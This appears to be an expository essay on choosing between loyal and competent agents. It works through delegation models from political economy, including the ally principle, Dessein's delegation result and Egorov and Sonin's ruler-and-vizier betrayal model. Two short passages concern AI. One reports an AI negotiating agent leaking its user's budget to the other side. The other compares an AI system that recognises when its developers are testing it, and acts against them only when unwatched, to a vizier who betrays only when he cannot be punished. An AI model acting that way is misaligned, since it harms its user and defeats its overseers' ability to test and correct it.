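# Loyalty versus competence in choosing which agents to empower

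## What it means to choose between ability and loyalty

People who hand authority to others often have to choose between an agent who is good at the work and one who is loyal. Political scientists study this choice in rulers who appoint ministers and legislatures that set up agencies, and economists study it in owners who hire managers. More recently, AI researchers have studied it in software that acts on behalf of a person or firm.

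Suppose a prime minister has to appoint a finance minister. One candidate is an old party ally who has never let her down but struggles with budgets. The other used to run the central bank, knows the public finances better than anyone in the country, and has his own ideas about what the state should spend. Whoever she appoints will make hundreds of decisions that she never sees. A company faces much the same choice if the AI system that does best on its tasks is also the one whose behaviour it is least sure of.

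Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe delegation as one entity charging another with fulfilling its goals. The principal (the prime minister, the company) hands over the task, and the agent (the minister, the AI system) takes it on. In the stricter sense that matters for questions of power, delegation means letting the agent decide. A principal who asks for an opinion and then makes the decision herself has only taken advice. Competence is how well the agent can judge a situation and carry out the task, whatever its aims. Loyalty is how reliably the agent acts in the principal's interests when it could do otherwise.

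The last clause of that definition is important because an agent needs freedom of action to use its greater ability or knowledge, a point that Korinek and Balwit trace to Max Weber. The same freedom lets the agent do damage when its goals differ from the principal's. The prime minister could dictate every line of the budget to the former central banker. That would keep his opinions out of it, but she would lose the benefit of the expertise she hired him for.

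### What counts as loyalty

Philosophers usually take loyalty to require more than reliable conduct. The working definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* is a disposition to persist in an attachment that one values for its own sake, even when persisting may leave one worse off. A principal doesn't need an agent to have this attachment. Even on the philosophers' account, the test of loyalty is arguably what people do rather than how strongly they feel, and a lawyer can be loyal to a client without feeling any warmth towards him.

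Loyalty is different from obedience. The philosopher John Ladd, in a passage that Ewin quotes, called blind obedience to every wish a perversion of loyalty. A finance minister who carries out the prime minister's instruction, knowing it will empty the treasury, obeys her but serves her badly. A loyal minister would object first, and might keep objecting as long as his opposition remained compatible with her interests. The economist Albert Hirschman called this kind of response "voice" and distinguished it from "exit", which is leaving.

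Loyalty also differs from agreement, though the two are harder to tell apart. For the legal theorist George Fletcher, the core of loyalty is that a loyal person would refuse to follow a competitor who tried to win them over. A party ally who shares the prime minister's views on every tax has not yet faced that test. While his agreement lasts, it is worth as much to her as loyalty would be, and she learns whether he is loyal when their interests diverge.

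An official can also build a spotless record without being loyal, if he behaves well only because he might be caught and punished. Huber and McCarty's *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance* models an official who has his own preferred policy and works under a statute that sets upper and lower limits on the outcome. If the outcome falls outside those limits, the legislature catches him with some probability and penalizes him. He moves away from his preferred policy only as far as the expected penalty pushes him. If either the chance of detection or the penalty is zero, the statute has no effect on what he does.

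When an AI system fails its user, it can be hard to tell whether it lacked loyalty or competence. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines loyalty as control of information, meaning that an agent neither leaks what an opponent could exploit nor lets an opponent's planted claims sway its decisions. It finds that general capability does not guarantee loyalty. In a staged rental negotiation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed its user's budget, which the paper counts as a failure of loyalty. It could equally be a failure of competence, if the system had no aim except the user's and did not recognize that the other side could use the figure. Another possible cause, which *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) emphasizes, is an objective of helping whoever is currently speaking, even when the speaker is negotiating against the user. The encyclopedia entry on loyalty contains an older case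 of the same kind, in which a dog that goes after a burglar's steak has not betrayed its owner, because the fault lies in its training. The owner is robbed either way, but poor training and treachery need different remedies.

### The squared-loss formula

If the decision is a number, one formula can represent both loyalty and competence. Suppose a finance minister has to set next year's borrowing, in billions. Let *x* be the figure the prime minister would choose if she knew everything relevant. The minister sets *x* + *b* + *e*, where *b* is his bias, the steady gap between what he wants and what she wants, and *e* is his error, which varies each time but averages zero. A loyal minister has a *b* near zero, and a competent one has an *e* with a small spread. The prime minister's loss is the squared distance from *x*, which is (*b* + *e*)², so a miss of 4 is four times as bad for her as a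 miss of 2.

She has to choose before she knows *e*, and perhaps without knowing *b*. Multiplying out the square gives *b*² + 2*be* + *e*². The middle term averages to zero as long as the errors have nothing to do with the bias. The average of *e*² is the variance of the error (the square of its standard deviation), and the average of *b*² is the square of the mean bias plus the variance of the bias. So:

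expected loss = (mean bias)² + variance of bias + variance of error

A shorter version of this formula is well known in the study of judgment. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave it as mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, and called it "completely trivial" but extremely important. The formula here adds the variance of the bias because a principal is often unsure what the agent wants.

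Huber and McCarty use the same kind of loss. Their official attempts one policy and gets another, and they define bureaucratic capacity as a small variance between the two. In one of their examples, the head of a pension system tries to set clear rules on eligibility, but subordinates favour particular people, refuse pensions to some who deserve them, or fail to come to work. Even if he wants exactly what the legislature wants, the legislature does not get the pension system it voted for.

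The prime minister can now choose among three candidates. The first is a loyal deputy with no bias whose errors have a standard deviation of 3. The second is an expert whose errors have a standard deviation of only 1, but everyone knows that this expert likes to borrow 2 billion more than the prime minister does. The third is an equally accurate expert whose bias nobody knows, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.

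| Candidate | (Mean bias)² | Variance of bias | Variance of error | Expected loss | Loss if she corrects for the mean bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal deputy | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Expert, known bias | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Expert, unknown bias | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The expert with the known bias is the best of the three candidates even if the prime minister doesn't correct for his bias. If she subtracts 2 billion from the figure he proposes, her expected loss drops to 1. The third candidate is the worst of the three, even though on average he wants exactly what she wants. She can't improve on his figure in the same way, because her best guess of his bias is already zero.

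"Disloyal" and "not trusted" are therefore different problems. The second candidate is biased away from the prime minister's interests, but she knows this and can plan around it. The third may be perfectly loyal, but she doesn't know enough about him to tell. People tend to confuse the two problems when they discuss whether someone "can be trusted". The formula shows why that is a mistake. A principal can often remove the harm from a known bias, while the harm from an unknown one remains until she learns more.

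The correction works only if she sees the figure before it takes effect, so she cannot have given the decision away completely. He must also not expect the correction. If he learns that she always subtracts 2, he can add 4.

She can learn about an unknown bias by checking past figures. Suppose the right level of borrowing becomes clear a year later, and the third candidate's bias and errors both follow a normal distribution. Comparing his first figure with the right one reduces the variance of her uncertainty about his bias from 9 to 0.9. If she corrects for what she has learned, her expected loss on the next budget falls from 10 to 1.9. She can't improve on the loyal deputy's figures this way, because his errors are new every year. For a post that involves the same kind of decision repeatedly, a short trial of the untested expert seems worthwhile.

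That conclusion depends heavily on the expert behaving in his first year as he will later. If he avoids acting on his own preferences while he is on trial, the prime minister learns only how he acts when she is watching. She may also be unable to tell from the result what he was aiming for. In Huber and McCarty's model, politicians see the outcome but not what the official was trying to do, and a single miss of 3 billion would be unremarkable for either the loyal deputy or the untested expert.

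Ability and loyalty are less separate in practice than in the formula. Huber and McCarty find that laws and threats have less influence on officials with low capacity, because someone who cannot control results has less to gain from trying to comply. They also point out that the separation of bias from error is a property of squared loss, and another measure of harm could mix the two.

The exact numbers 9, 5 and 10 don't deserve much weight. They show how the terms trade off against each other, but no prime minister could measure her candidates this way. The economist Konstantin Sonin made a similar point about a formal model of loyalty and competence in dictators' appointees that he had co-written. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), he called it a "toy model", one that gives a rough idea of how things work and is often impractical for precise estimates.

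### Betrayal

A bias harms the principal a little with every decision. Betrayal is a rare, deliberate and damaging act against her, such as the minister selling the budget to speculators before he announces it, or joining a plot to remove her. The expected harm from betrayal is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do.

Suppose the expert would add 10 units of value a year more than the loyal deputy, but has a 1% chance each year of betraying the prime minister. If betrayal would do 500 units of damage, the expected loss is 5 a year and he is worth appointing. If it would do 5,000, the expected loss is 50 a year and he is not. The break-even point is 1,000 units of damage. His ability and the chance of betrayal are the same in each case, so the choice depends entirely on how much harm he could do from the post.

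The probability of betrayal is the hard part to estimate. A man with a 1% yearly chance of betrayal has about an 82% chance of getting through twenty years without one. If a betrayal would do damage of 5,000, the prime minister would need someone whose yearly chance is below 0.2%, and a man at that threshold gets through twenty years about 96% of the time. A clean twenty-year record therefore hardly helps her tell the two men apart. She would need roughly 1,500 clean years to conclude, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the yearly chance was below 0.2%. She can learn about a steady bias from a few budgets, but she will mostly have to judge the risk of betrayal from the agent's motives and opportunities.

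Multiplying probability by damage also assumes that the leader's luck will average out over many years, but if the first betrayal costs her office or her life, she has no later years to average over. She should probably demand a wider margin than the calculation implies. The 1% risk may also not be fixed, since the man chooses when to act and his ability may itself make betrayal more likely.

### Whom to choose, and how much authority to give

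Besides choosing whom to appoint, the prime minister has to decide how much the appointee may settle on his own. The ally principle, the best-known rule in this field, covers both decisions. *Delegating to Enemies* (Gersen and Vermeule, 2012) states that under this principle, all else equal, principals will delegate more authority to agents who share their preferences.

The decision-maker could keep the decision and use the expert as an adviser, but an adviser with different aims has reason to slant what he tells her. Foerster and Habermacher, summarizing a 2002 result by the economist Wouter Dessein, write that decision-makers often delegate to avoid losing information this way, but may keep authority and accept noisy advice when the two sides' objectives differ greatly.

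She could also let him decide within limits. Laussel and Long (2019) study voters who write a constitution without knowing what a future incumbent will want or what circumstances he will face. The voters do best to set a floor and a ceiling on policy and let the incumbent choose anything in between, with a wider range when circumstances are less predictable. But Bawn (1995), in *Political Control Versus Expertise*, argues that the procedures the US Congress uses to keep agencies under political control yield little new technical information, and that those designed for technical competence often let policy drift from what legislators intended.

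How much authority a post carries can change who should be appointed to it. If the expert could do 5,000 in damage, the prime minister should turn him down. Suppose that a borrowing ceiling and an independent auditor would limit the damage to 500 but reduce what he adds each year from 10 to 7. His expected damage would then be 5 a year, less than he adds, so she should appoint him. She therefore needs some idea of the powers each candidate would hold before she can rank them.

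## When a biased expert is the better choice

In the squared-loss example, the prime minister's best candidate was an expert who wanted to borrow 2 billion more than she did. That choice violates the ally principle, under which she should empower the person whose preferences are closest to her own. The principle holds under certain conditions, and most of the theory of delegation concerns what happens when those conditions fail.

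### The ally principle

*Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004) examines which assumptions the standard results about delegation depend on. As *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010) summarizes its findings, the principal always does best with the agent whose preferences are closest to its own if the agents are fully informed and differ only in what they want. This rule no longer holds if some agents are more capable than others, or if the agents are not fully informed.

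Under the squared-loss formula, the expert with the known bias does better than the loyal deputy as long as the square of his bias is below 9 − 1 = 8, so his bias could be as large as about 2.8 billion. He has this margin because he is more able. If both candidates made errors of the same size, the subtraction would give zero, and any bias would make him the worse choice.

Jo points out that the rule can also fail because principals usually hand power to an organization. In Jo's model, a subordinate proposes a policy, and changing it takes the boss time and effort. Suppose the prime minister's civil servants want to borrow 5 billion more than she does, and her finance minister won't bother to correct a figure within 2 billion of his own preference. The civil servants will then propose 2 billion more than he wants. If he shares the prime minister's aims, she ends up with 2 billion too much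 borrowing. If he wants to borrow 2 billion less than she does, she gets the figure she wanted.

Jo also separates choosing an agent from choosing how much discretion to give that agent. In Huber and McCarty's model of officials with low capacity, the legislature gives more discretion to an agent whose views are further from its own, but it would still be better off with an agent whose views are closer.

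Tests of the ally principle have given mixed results. Researchers have no good measure of what an agency wants, so most check whether legislators delegate more when one party controls both the legislature and the executive. According to Jo's review, David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found less delegation under divided government in major acts of Congress after the Second World War. Volden found no such link in state welfare programmes from 1935 to 1996. These tests seem a weak guide to choosing between a loyal deputy and a biased expert, because they measure how much legislators delegate, not which candidate they would pick.

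### Delegating, asking or deciding alone

If the prime minister has only one expert available, she has to decide how to use him. Suppose he knows exactly how much the government should borrow, while she knows only that the right figure lies between 0 and 100 billion, with every figure equally likely. In units of 100 billion, the right figure *x* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. She wants to borrow *x*, the expert wants to borrow *x* + *b*, and both know *b*. Each one's loss is the squared distance between the amount borrowed and the amount he or she wants.

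If she delegates, he sets *x* + *b* every time and her loss is *b*². If she decides alone, her best choice is the middle of the range, and her expected loss is the average of (*x* − ½)², which is 1/12. Delegation is better when *b*² is below 1/12, or *b* is below about 0.289, so she should let him decide even if he always wants to borrow 28 billion too much.

She could also ask him for the figure and decide herself. If she took his word for it, he would report *x* + *b*, and if she subtracted *b*, he would add more. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in equilibrium the expert in effect reveals only which interval the true figure lies in.

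In the simplest case he says "low" if *x* is below some cut-off *t* and "high" if it is above. She responds with the middle of the interval he reports, which is *t*/2 or (1 + *t*)/2. For his report to be honest, he must be indifferent between the two responses when *x* is exactly at the cut-off, so the figure he wants there, *t* + *b*, must equal their midpoint, (1 + 2*t*)/4. This gives *t* = ½ − 2*b*, which is above zero only if *b* is below 0.25. With a larger bias he would say "high" whatever he knew, and she would learn nothing.

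Her expected loss from this two-word advice is *b*² + 1/48, which is 1/48 more than the *b*² she would lose by delegating. A smaller bias allows reports with more intervals. With *N* intervals, her loss is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3, which is greater than *b*² whenever *N* is at least two. Delegation therefore does better than advice whenever the advice carries any information. When *b* is between 0.25 and 0.289, advice carries no information, and she should still delegate.

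*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a principal does better by delegating a decision to a biased expert than by asking for the expert's advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

The prime minister can do better still by setting a ceiling. Her best ceiling is 1 − *b*, and it affects the expert only when the right figure is above 1 − 2*b*. Her expected loss is then *b*² − 4*b*³/3, which stays below 1/12 until *b* reaches 0.5.

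| Expert's bias | She delegates | She delegates with a ceiling | She asks, then decides | She decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.0159 | 0.0833 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |
| 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 0.0608 | 0.0833 |
| 0.27 | 0.0729 | 0.0467 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0.0653 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

An expert with a bias of 35 billion is too biased for her to let him choose without restriction, but she should still let him choose any figure up to 65 billion. The 0.289 threshold therefore applies only to unrestricted delegation.

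A veto is less useful to the principal than a ceiling. Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically leaves her worse off unless the conflict is extreme, even though it lets her block bad proposals. This is probably because the expert adjusts his proposal to avoid a veto, so his figure reflects less of what he knows.

### What the threshold depends on

The number 0.289 is the standard deviation of a uniform distribution on 0 to 1. With squared losses and a perfectly informed expert, the principal should delegate when the expert's bias is smaller than the standard deviation of her own uncertainty. If the prime minister could narrow the right figure down to a range of 20 billion, she should accept a bias of at most about 5.8 billion. The threshold is lower if the expert makes mistakes. For example, it falls from 0.289 to about 0.208 if his errors have a standard deviation of 0.2.

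The shape of the prime minister's loss matters less than one might expect. If her loss were the distance from the right figure, it would be *b* if she delegated and 0.25 on average if she decided alone, so the threshold would be 0.25. This fits Bendor and Meirowitz's finding that surprisingly few results about delegation depend on risk aversion.

They found that many more results depend on assuming that the principal faces the same uncertainty whichever policy she chooses, an assumption that usually gets little attention. A real prime minister probably knows much more about the effects of repeating last year's budget than about those of a new one. If she knows that repeating it would bring a loss of 0.02, she should delegate only to an expert whose bias is below 0.14.

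The example also allows the right answer to fall anywhere in a continuous range. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, show that with finitely many possible situations and an intermediate bias, an agent whose views are slightly closer to the principal's may not be better, and the principal may even prefer an amateur. To see how closeness can stop mattering, suppose the right figure is always either 20 or 80 billion, and the prime minister allows no others. An expert who wants 25 billion too much will still choose 20 when 20 is right, because the 45 he wants is nearer to 20 than to 80. She would gain nothing by replacing him with someone who shared her views exactly.

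The assumption that I would expect to fail most often in practice is that she cannot check what the expert tells her.

A finance minister can often show the forecasts and accounts behind his figure. If she could see all of his evidence, she could work out *x* herself and lose nothing, so delegation would have no advantage over advice. But he would still have to gather the evidence and be willing to show it to her.

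### Experts who work harder because they disagree

When finding the answer takes effort that the principal cannot observe, an agent's bias can affect how hard he works. Prendergast (2007) argues in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* that bureaucrats should therefore be biased, sometimes favouring their clients more than the principal does and sometimes being more hostile to them.

The working version, *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), considers an official who decides whether a client receives a benefit. More effort makes the right decision more likely. The official cares about the client's welfare to some degree, which may be negative, so a sympathetic official works harder if accuracy helps clients on average, and a hostile one works harder if accuracy hurts them. Accuracy helps clients when this sum is positive:

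β₁(1 − ρ₁) + β₀(1 − ρ₀)

Here β₁ is what a deserving client gains from receiving the benefit, and β₀ is what an undeserving client gains from being refused it. The terms ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the chances that someone corrects a wrong refusal and a wrong approval, respectively.

A patient who doesn't need heart surgery is better off without it, so both β terms are positive and the most sympathetic doctor is the best choice. Tax cheats want to escape an audit at least as much as honest taxpayers do, which favours hostile inspectors. Many cases lie between these two. Suppose a deserving applicant gains 10 from a welfare payment and an undeserving one gains 8, so β₀ is −8. If nobody corrects any mistakes, the β terms sum to 2 and sympathetic officials work harder. If applicants' complaints reverse half of the wrong refusals but no wrong approvals are reversed, the sum is 5 − 8 = −3 and hostile officials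 work harder.

The evidence in the working version is suggestive at best. In a 1964 survey of social workers, 83% considered serving clients important, while only 9% said the same of obligations to taxpayers or helping the general public. Studies of police officers describe much less sympathy for suspects. These attitudes match the model's predictions, but they do not show that the bias makes either group work harder.

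The result also assumes that the principal can see the official's information and that the official cannot recommend anything it does not support. This assumption removes most of the usual harm of bias. A hostile inspector can investigate more thoroughly but cannot invent an offence. If he could, the principal would have to weigh his extra effort against his false findings.

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) makes a related case for advisers who disagree with the principal about the facts. Suppose the prime minister and her adviser both want the right borrowing figure, but she expects it to be 50 billion and he expects 60 billion. The adviser can look for evidence that deserves as much weight as their initial opinions. If he finds some and shows it to her, each of them moves halfway towards it, and their disagreement shrinks from 10 billion to 5 billion. In his view, the loss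 from her mistaken opinion, measured as the square of the gap, falls from 100 to 25. An adviser who agreed with her from the start would not have this extra reason to look for evidence.

In this model the adviser can hide evidence but cannot forge it. If he reports nothing, the prime minister suspects that he has found evidence for a low figure, and she borrows less than 50 billion. To avoid that outcome, he works harder to find evidence. The drawback for her is that he sometimes hides what he finds. Che and Kartik show that when the disagreement is small, this drawback is negligible but the benefit from his extra effort is not, so an adviser who disagrees slightly is better than one who fully agrees.

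The argument is weaker when the adviser's bias is a difference in what he wants. An adviser who also expects 50 billion but wants to borrow 10 billion more than the prime minister has no reason to think that evidence will persuade her. He still works harder to avoid her suspicion, but when his bias is small, the loss from hidden evidence roughly cancels this gain. In Che and Kartik's numerical example, the principal benefited only once the adviser's bias exceeded about 1.4, roughly twice the standard deviation of her uncertainty.

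These benefits also depend on her making the decision herself. An adviser who can set the borrowing figure will choose 60 billion if he finds nothing, so he has less reason to look. Che and Kartik conclude that a principal who delegates should choose someone like-minded, but that she does better to keep authority and choose an adviser who disagrees with her a little. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole had argued that authority encourages an agent to gather information. But in their model, both sides prefer the same decision when neither has learned anything, so an agent who finds nothing has no differing opinion to act on.

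Dessein's advice to delegate and Che and Kartik's advice to keep control rest on different assumptions about the expert. Dessein assumes that the expert already knows the answer but cannot prove it. In Che and Kartik's model, the adviser has to search for evidence, which he can then show to the decision-maker. The prime minister should therefore lean towards delegating when she would have to take her minister's judgment on trust, and towards keeping the decision when he can document his case.

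### Large stakes, unknown bias and permanent authority

Higher stakes do not always favour the loyal choice. Suppose that doubling a miss makes the loss sixteen times as large, instead of four times as under squared loss. The prime minister's average loss is then 1/80 if she decides alone and *b*⁴ if she delegates, so the bias below which delegating is better rises from 0.289 to about 0.334. A steady, moderate bias becomes more attractive as she grows more averse to large misses, because on her own she will sometimes miss by nearly 50 billion, whereas the expert always misses by the same amount.

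The opposite holds when the expert's bias is unknown. If the bias is normally distributed around zero, the threshold for its standard deviation is 0.289 under squared loss but only about 0.254 under the steeper loss, because the steeper loss gives more weight to the possibility that the bias is very large.

Both calculations assume that an expert can do nothing worse than impose his bias. Suppose that an expert with a bias of 0.1 also has a 0.1% chance of doing something ruinous. Leaving that risk aside, delegating to him reduces the prime minister's expected loss by about 0.073 compared with deciding alone. She should therefore still delegate if the ruinous act would cause a loss of less than about 73, which is some 290 times the loss from the worst mistake she could make by choosing the middle of the range. If he could do more damage than that, she can't rely on the 0.289 threshold to decide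 whether to delegate.

When she cannot measure the bias, she may not know its direction either, so she needs both a ceiling and the floor that Laussel and Long recommend. She also should not assume that most applicants are moderate. In Prendergast's model, when officials know their own preferences and the employer does not, the applicants tend to be the most and least suitable candidates. The least suitable will accept some financial penalty for the chance to act on their preferences. Higher pay can make matters worse by attracting people with little interest in the work.

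Dessein's case for delegation depends on the prime minister leaving the expert's figure alone. If she can change it, his decision becomes another piece of unreliable advice. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek study a principal who deals with a long series of biased agents. They find that when the biases are small, the best arrangement is almost always to let the agent decide up to a threshold. The prime minister's future dealings with experts may give her a reason to let decisions within that limit stand, even when no law compels her to.

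Civil service rules make some of this protection permanent, since politicians cannot dismiss tenured officials for their views. Gailmard and Patty (2007) argue that the civil service underpins the American bureaucracy's expertise. In their formal model, the civil service gives politicians the best outcomes available, although politicians did not create it for that reason.

The prime minister can leave an expert's decisions alone and still keep the power to replace him. Suppose there is an 80% chance that his bias is 0.1 and a 20% chance that it is 0.7. Her expected loss is 0.106 a year if he decides and about 0.083 if she decides alone, so she should not appoint him permanently without limits on what he can decide. If she can dismiss him after a year and decide alone if his bias turns out to be 0.7, her expected loss in the second year falls to about 0.025. Over two years she would lose about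 0.131, compared with 0.167 if she had never appointed him. She gets this advantage only if a heavily biased expert shows his bias while she can still dismiss him.

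## Why ability can make betrayal more likely

An able expert may be better than a mediocre one at choosing when to act against the prime minister, which would make her power to dismiss him less useful. His ability would then affect how far she can trust him. The squared-loss formula and the break-even calculation for betrayal both leave out this effect.

*Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) formally models the link between ability and betrayal. A ruler relies on a vizier, the chief minister of a sultan's court, to tell her which attackers are dangerous. A vizier who can distinguish dangerous attackers from weak ones also knows which are worth joining. Every vizier in the model would betray the ruler for a large enough bribe, and his ability helps determine how large it has to be. Summarizing the argument of his "toy model" in The Moscow Times, Sonin said that competent appointees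 tend to notice a leader's weaknesses and change sides sooner.

### The ruler, the vizier and the enemy

An enemy attacks the ruler. With probability *q* the enemy is strong and will overthrow her unless she takes precautions, such as moving troops to the capital. A weak enemy fails whatever she does. Precautions always work but reduce her payoff by *C*, so she wants to take them only when the enemy is strong. However, she can't tell which kind she faces.

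The vizier always recognizes a strong enemy, but he recognizes a weak one only with probability θ and otherwise mistakes it for a strong one. θ is his competence, so in this model a more competent vizier differs only in raising fewer false alarms. He raises none at θ = 1, while at θ = 0 he thinks every enemy is strong and the ruler learns nothing from him. According to Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, the advantage of an able agent is that the ruler doesn't spend resources on countering weak threats.

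The ruler moves first, picking a vizier whose competence she knows and promising him a wage *w_f* if he warns her truthfully and a lower wage *w_b* if he betrays her and the attack fails. The enemy then appears, the vizier judges its strength, and the enemy offers him a bribe *B* that it will pay only if it takes power. He either warns the ruler or accepts the bribe and tells her she has nothing to fear. She decides whether to take precautions, the attack succeeds or fails, and whoever holds power at the end pays the vizier whatever they owe him.

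Strong enemies never look weak, so if the enemy looks weak to the agent, he can be sure that it is. He then stays loyal, because a bribe from an enemy who is bound to lose is worth nothing. He is tempted to switch sides only when the enemy looks strong.

### The price of betrayal

Some of the enemies who look strong to the vizier are weak ones that he has misjudged. Out of all attacks, a share *q* come from strong enemies and a share (1 − *q*)(1 − θ) come from weak enemies who look strong. When an enemy looks strong, the probability that it really is strong is therefore

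P = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − θ))

If the vizier warns the ruler, he gets *w_f* for certain. If he takes the bribe, he gets *B* with probability *P* and *w_b* otherwise. He stays loyal as long as *w_f* is at least *PB* + (1 − *P*)*w_b*, which rearranges to

B ≤ w_f + (1 − θ) × ((1 − q)/q) × (w_f − w_b)

The right-hand side is the price of betrayal, the largest bribe the vizier will refuse. Suppose the wage for a warning is 10, the wage after a failed betrayal is 0, and half of all enemies are strong. A vizier with θ = 0 cannot tell whether the enemy will win. He would collect the bribe only half the time, so he refuses anything up to 20. At θ = 0.5, an enemy who looks strong is strong two times out of three, and the price falls to 15. At θ = 1, he knows that treason will succeed, so he takes any bribe above 10, the wage he would give up.

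An able vizier will betray his ruler for a smaller bribe than other viziers would, because he takes no risk in doing so. He is no greedier than they are and has no more sympathy for the enemy.

Able viziers don't always betray more often, however. If the enemy offers 25, all three viziers accept whenever the enemy looks strong to them. The vizier with θ = 0 then betrays the ruler in every attack, the one with θ = 0.5 in three attacks out of four, and the one with θ = 1 in only half, because he can see when treason will fail. The ruler gains nothing from this, because the plots he avoids would have failed anyway, and she loses power in half of the attacks whichever vizier she has. Ability makes her less safe only when the bribe is between 10 and 20, which is enough to tempt an able vizier but not a useless one. If she also loses money or lives in failed plots, she has a reason to prefer the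 able vizier when bribes are large.

### How able a vizier to choose

The ruler does not know in advance how much the enemy will offer. Suppose that every bribe from 0 to *A* is equally likely, where *A* is the enemy's resources, and that *w_b* is 0. Let *x* = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − θ) be the share of attacks that look strong to the vizier. A more able vizier has a smaller *x*.

If the ruler wants him to refuse a share *u* of the possible bribes, the loyalty condition requires a wage of *quA*/*x*. She has to pay the same wage when he correctly reports a weak enemy, because he would otherwise raise false alarms to collect it. An abler vizier therefore saves her money on precautions but costs her more in wages. The part of her total cost that depends on his ability comes to

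u × (Cx + qA/x)

Whatever *u* she chooses, this is smallest when *x* is the square root of *Aq*/*C*. Putting that back in terms of competence gives

θ* = 1 − (√(Aq/C) − q)/(1 − q)

The ruler chooses a less able vizier when the enemy is richer and an abler one when precautions are more expensive. She usually also chooses a less able vizier when the enemy is more likely to be strong, but the effect can reverse if she would already choose a very able one. For example, if *A* is 3 and *C* is 6, raising *q* from 0.25 to 0.30 raises θ* slightly, from 0.86 to 0.88.

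The table shows her best choices when a quarter of enemies are strong, precautions cost 6 and staying in power is worth 20 to her.

| Enemy's resources (*A*) | Best competence (θ*) | Wage | Share of bribes the vizier refuses | Chance that an attack overthrows the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 55% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 31% | 17% |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 17% | 21% |

Even when she chooses optimally, the ruler doesn't pay her vizier enough to guarantee his loyalty. As the enemy gets richer, she hires a less able vizier and pays him less, because each extra coin in wages protects her against a smaller share of the bribes the enemy might offer.

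The choice of vizier makes only a small difference in this example. When *A* is 4, the ruler's expected payoff is 15.30 with the best vizier and 15.06 with a perfectly competent one. She could get 15 by hiring nobody and never taking precautions.

For some values, the formula gives a vizier whom the ruler should not hire. If half of all enemies are strong and the other values stay the same, resources of 8, 10 and 11 give a θ* of about 0.37, 0.17 and 0.09, respectively. But with resources of 8, the ruler can expect only about 11.1 from the best vizier at his optimal wage, while taking precautions against every enemy would leave her with 20 − 6 = 14.

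All these examples also require the ruler's value of power, *Y*, to be larger than *A*. The 2011 paper prints the opposite inequality, but this is probably a misprint, because it would make the printed wage formula give a negative wage whenever θ* is between 0 and 1.

### Why punishment does so little

The ruler could threaten a traitor with something worse than losing his wage, but Egorov and Sonin point out that she can carry out any punishment only if she survives the betrayal.

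Suppose that she can inflict harm worth 40 on a vizier who betrays her and fails. In the loyalty condition, *w_b* falls from 0 to −40. The price of betrayal rises from 20 to 60 for the useless vizier but stays at 10 for the perfectly competent one, because he betrays her only when he knows that she will not be there to punish him. A civil servant who knows which accounts the auditors will open is in a similar position, as is an AI system that can tell when its developers are testing it.

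Courts change this because they can punish a traitor even after the person he betrayed is gone. Egorov and Sonin contrast a dictatorship with the corporate world, where a third party can enforce a contract whatever happens to the boss. If a court took 40 from the traitor whether or not his plot succeeded, even the perfectly competent vizier would refuse to betray his ruler for less than 50.

| Competence (θ) | Traitor only loses his wage | Ruler also punishes him if she survives | Court punishes him either way |
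|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 35 | 75 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

Even in the last column, an able vizier will betray for a smaller bribe than a useless one. But a principal backed by courts can raise the necessary bribe beyond what most enemies could pay, so she has less need to settle for a mediocre agent. The problem is therefore probably much less severe for a prime minister than for a dictator. For example, a finance minister who sold the budget to speculators could go to prison even if the scandal had brought down the prime minister's government.

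Harsher penalties may also push a dictator further towards mediocre viziers. The penalties make less able viziers more loyal but have no effect on the most able one's loyalty, so the gap in loyalty between them grows.

### Succession and repression

Egorov and Sonin also extend the 2011 model to multiple periods to study the succession problem that insecure rulers face. The one-period version already suggests why the end of a reign is dangerous. If age or illness lowers the value of holding on to power, *Y*, from 20 to 18 for the ruler in the first row of the earlier table, she pays the vizier less, and he refuses 30% of bribes instead of 55%. At a value of 16, he refuses only 5%. Her best choice of competence does not change, because *Y* does not appear in the formula for θ*.

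A ruler also has a stake in what happens to her after she loses. Egorov and Sonin (2026) build a later model around this in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*. The ruler again relies on an adviser to tell her when she is vulnerable, and he may have friends in the opposition who would reward him if she fell. His wage and punishment are fixed, so she can only choose how able he is. With a wage of 10, no punishment and even odds that she is vulnerable, an adviser who is right half the time turns down any reward up to 20. That limit falls to about 13.3 for an adviser who is right three quarters of the time, and to 10 for one who is always right.

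In this version, a ruler who has more to lose if she is removed from office does choose a less able adviser, because she cares more about avoiding treason and less about wasting money on precautions.

The stakes of losing power depend on how rulers treat defeated rivals. After each struggle, the winner decides whether to execute the loser. An execution removes a rival and may give the winner a period without challenges. But it also gives her a reputation for killing rivals, so the next person to defeat her will execute her. With her life at stake, she picks a safer and less able adviser, who makes more mistakes. In any equilibrium where rulers execute rivals, more effective repression leads to less able advisers.

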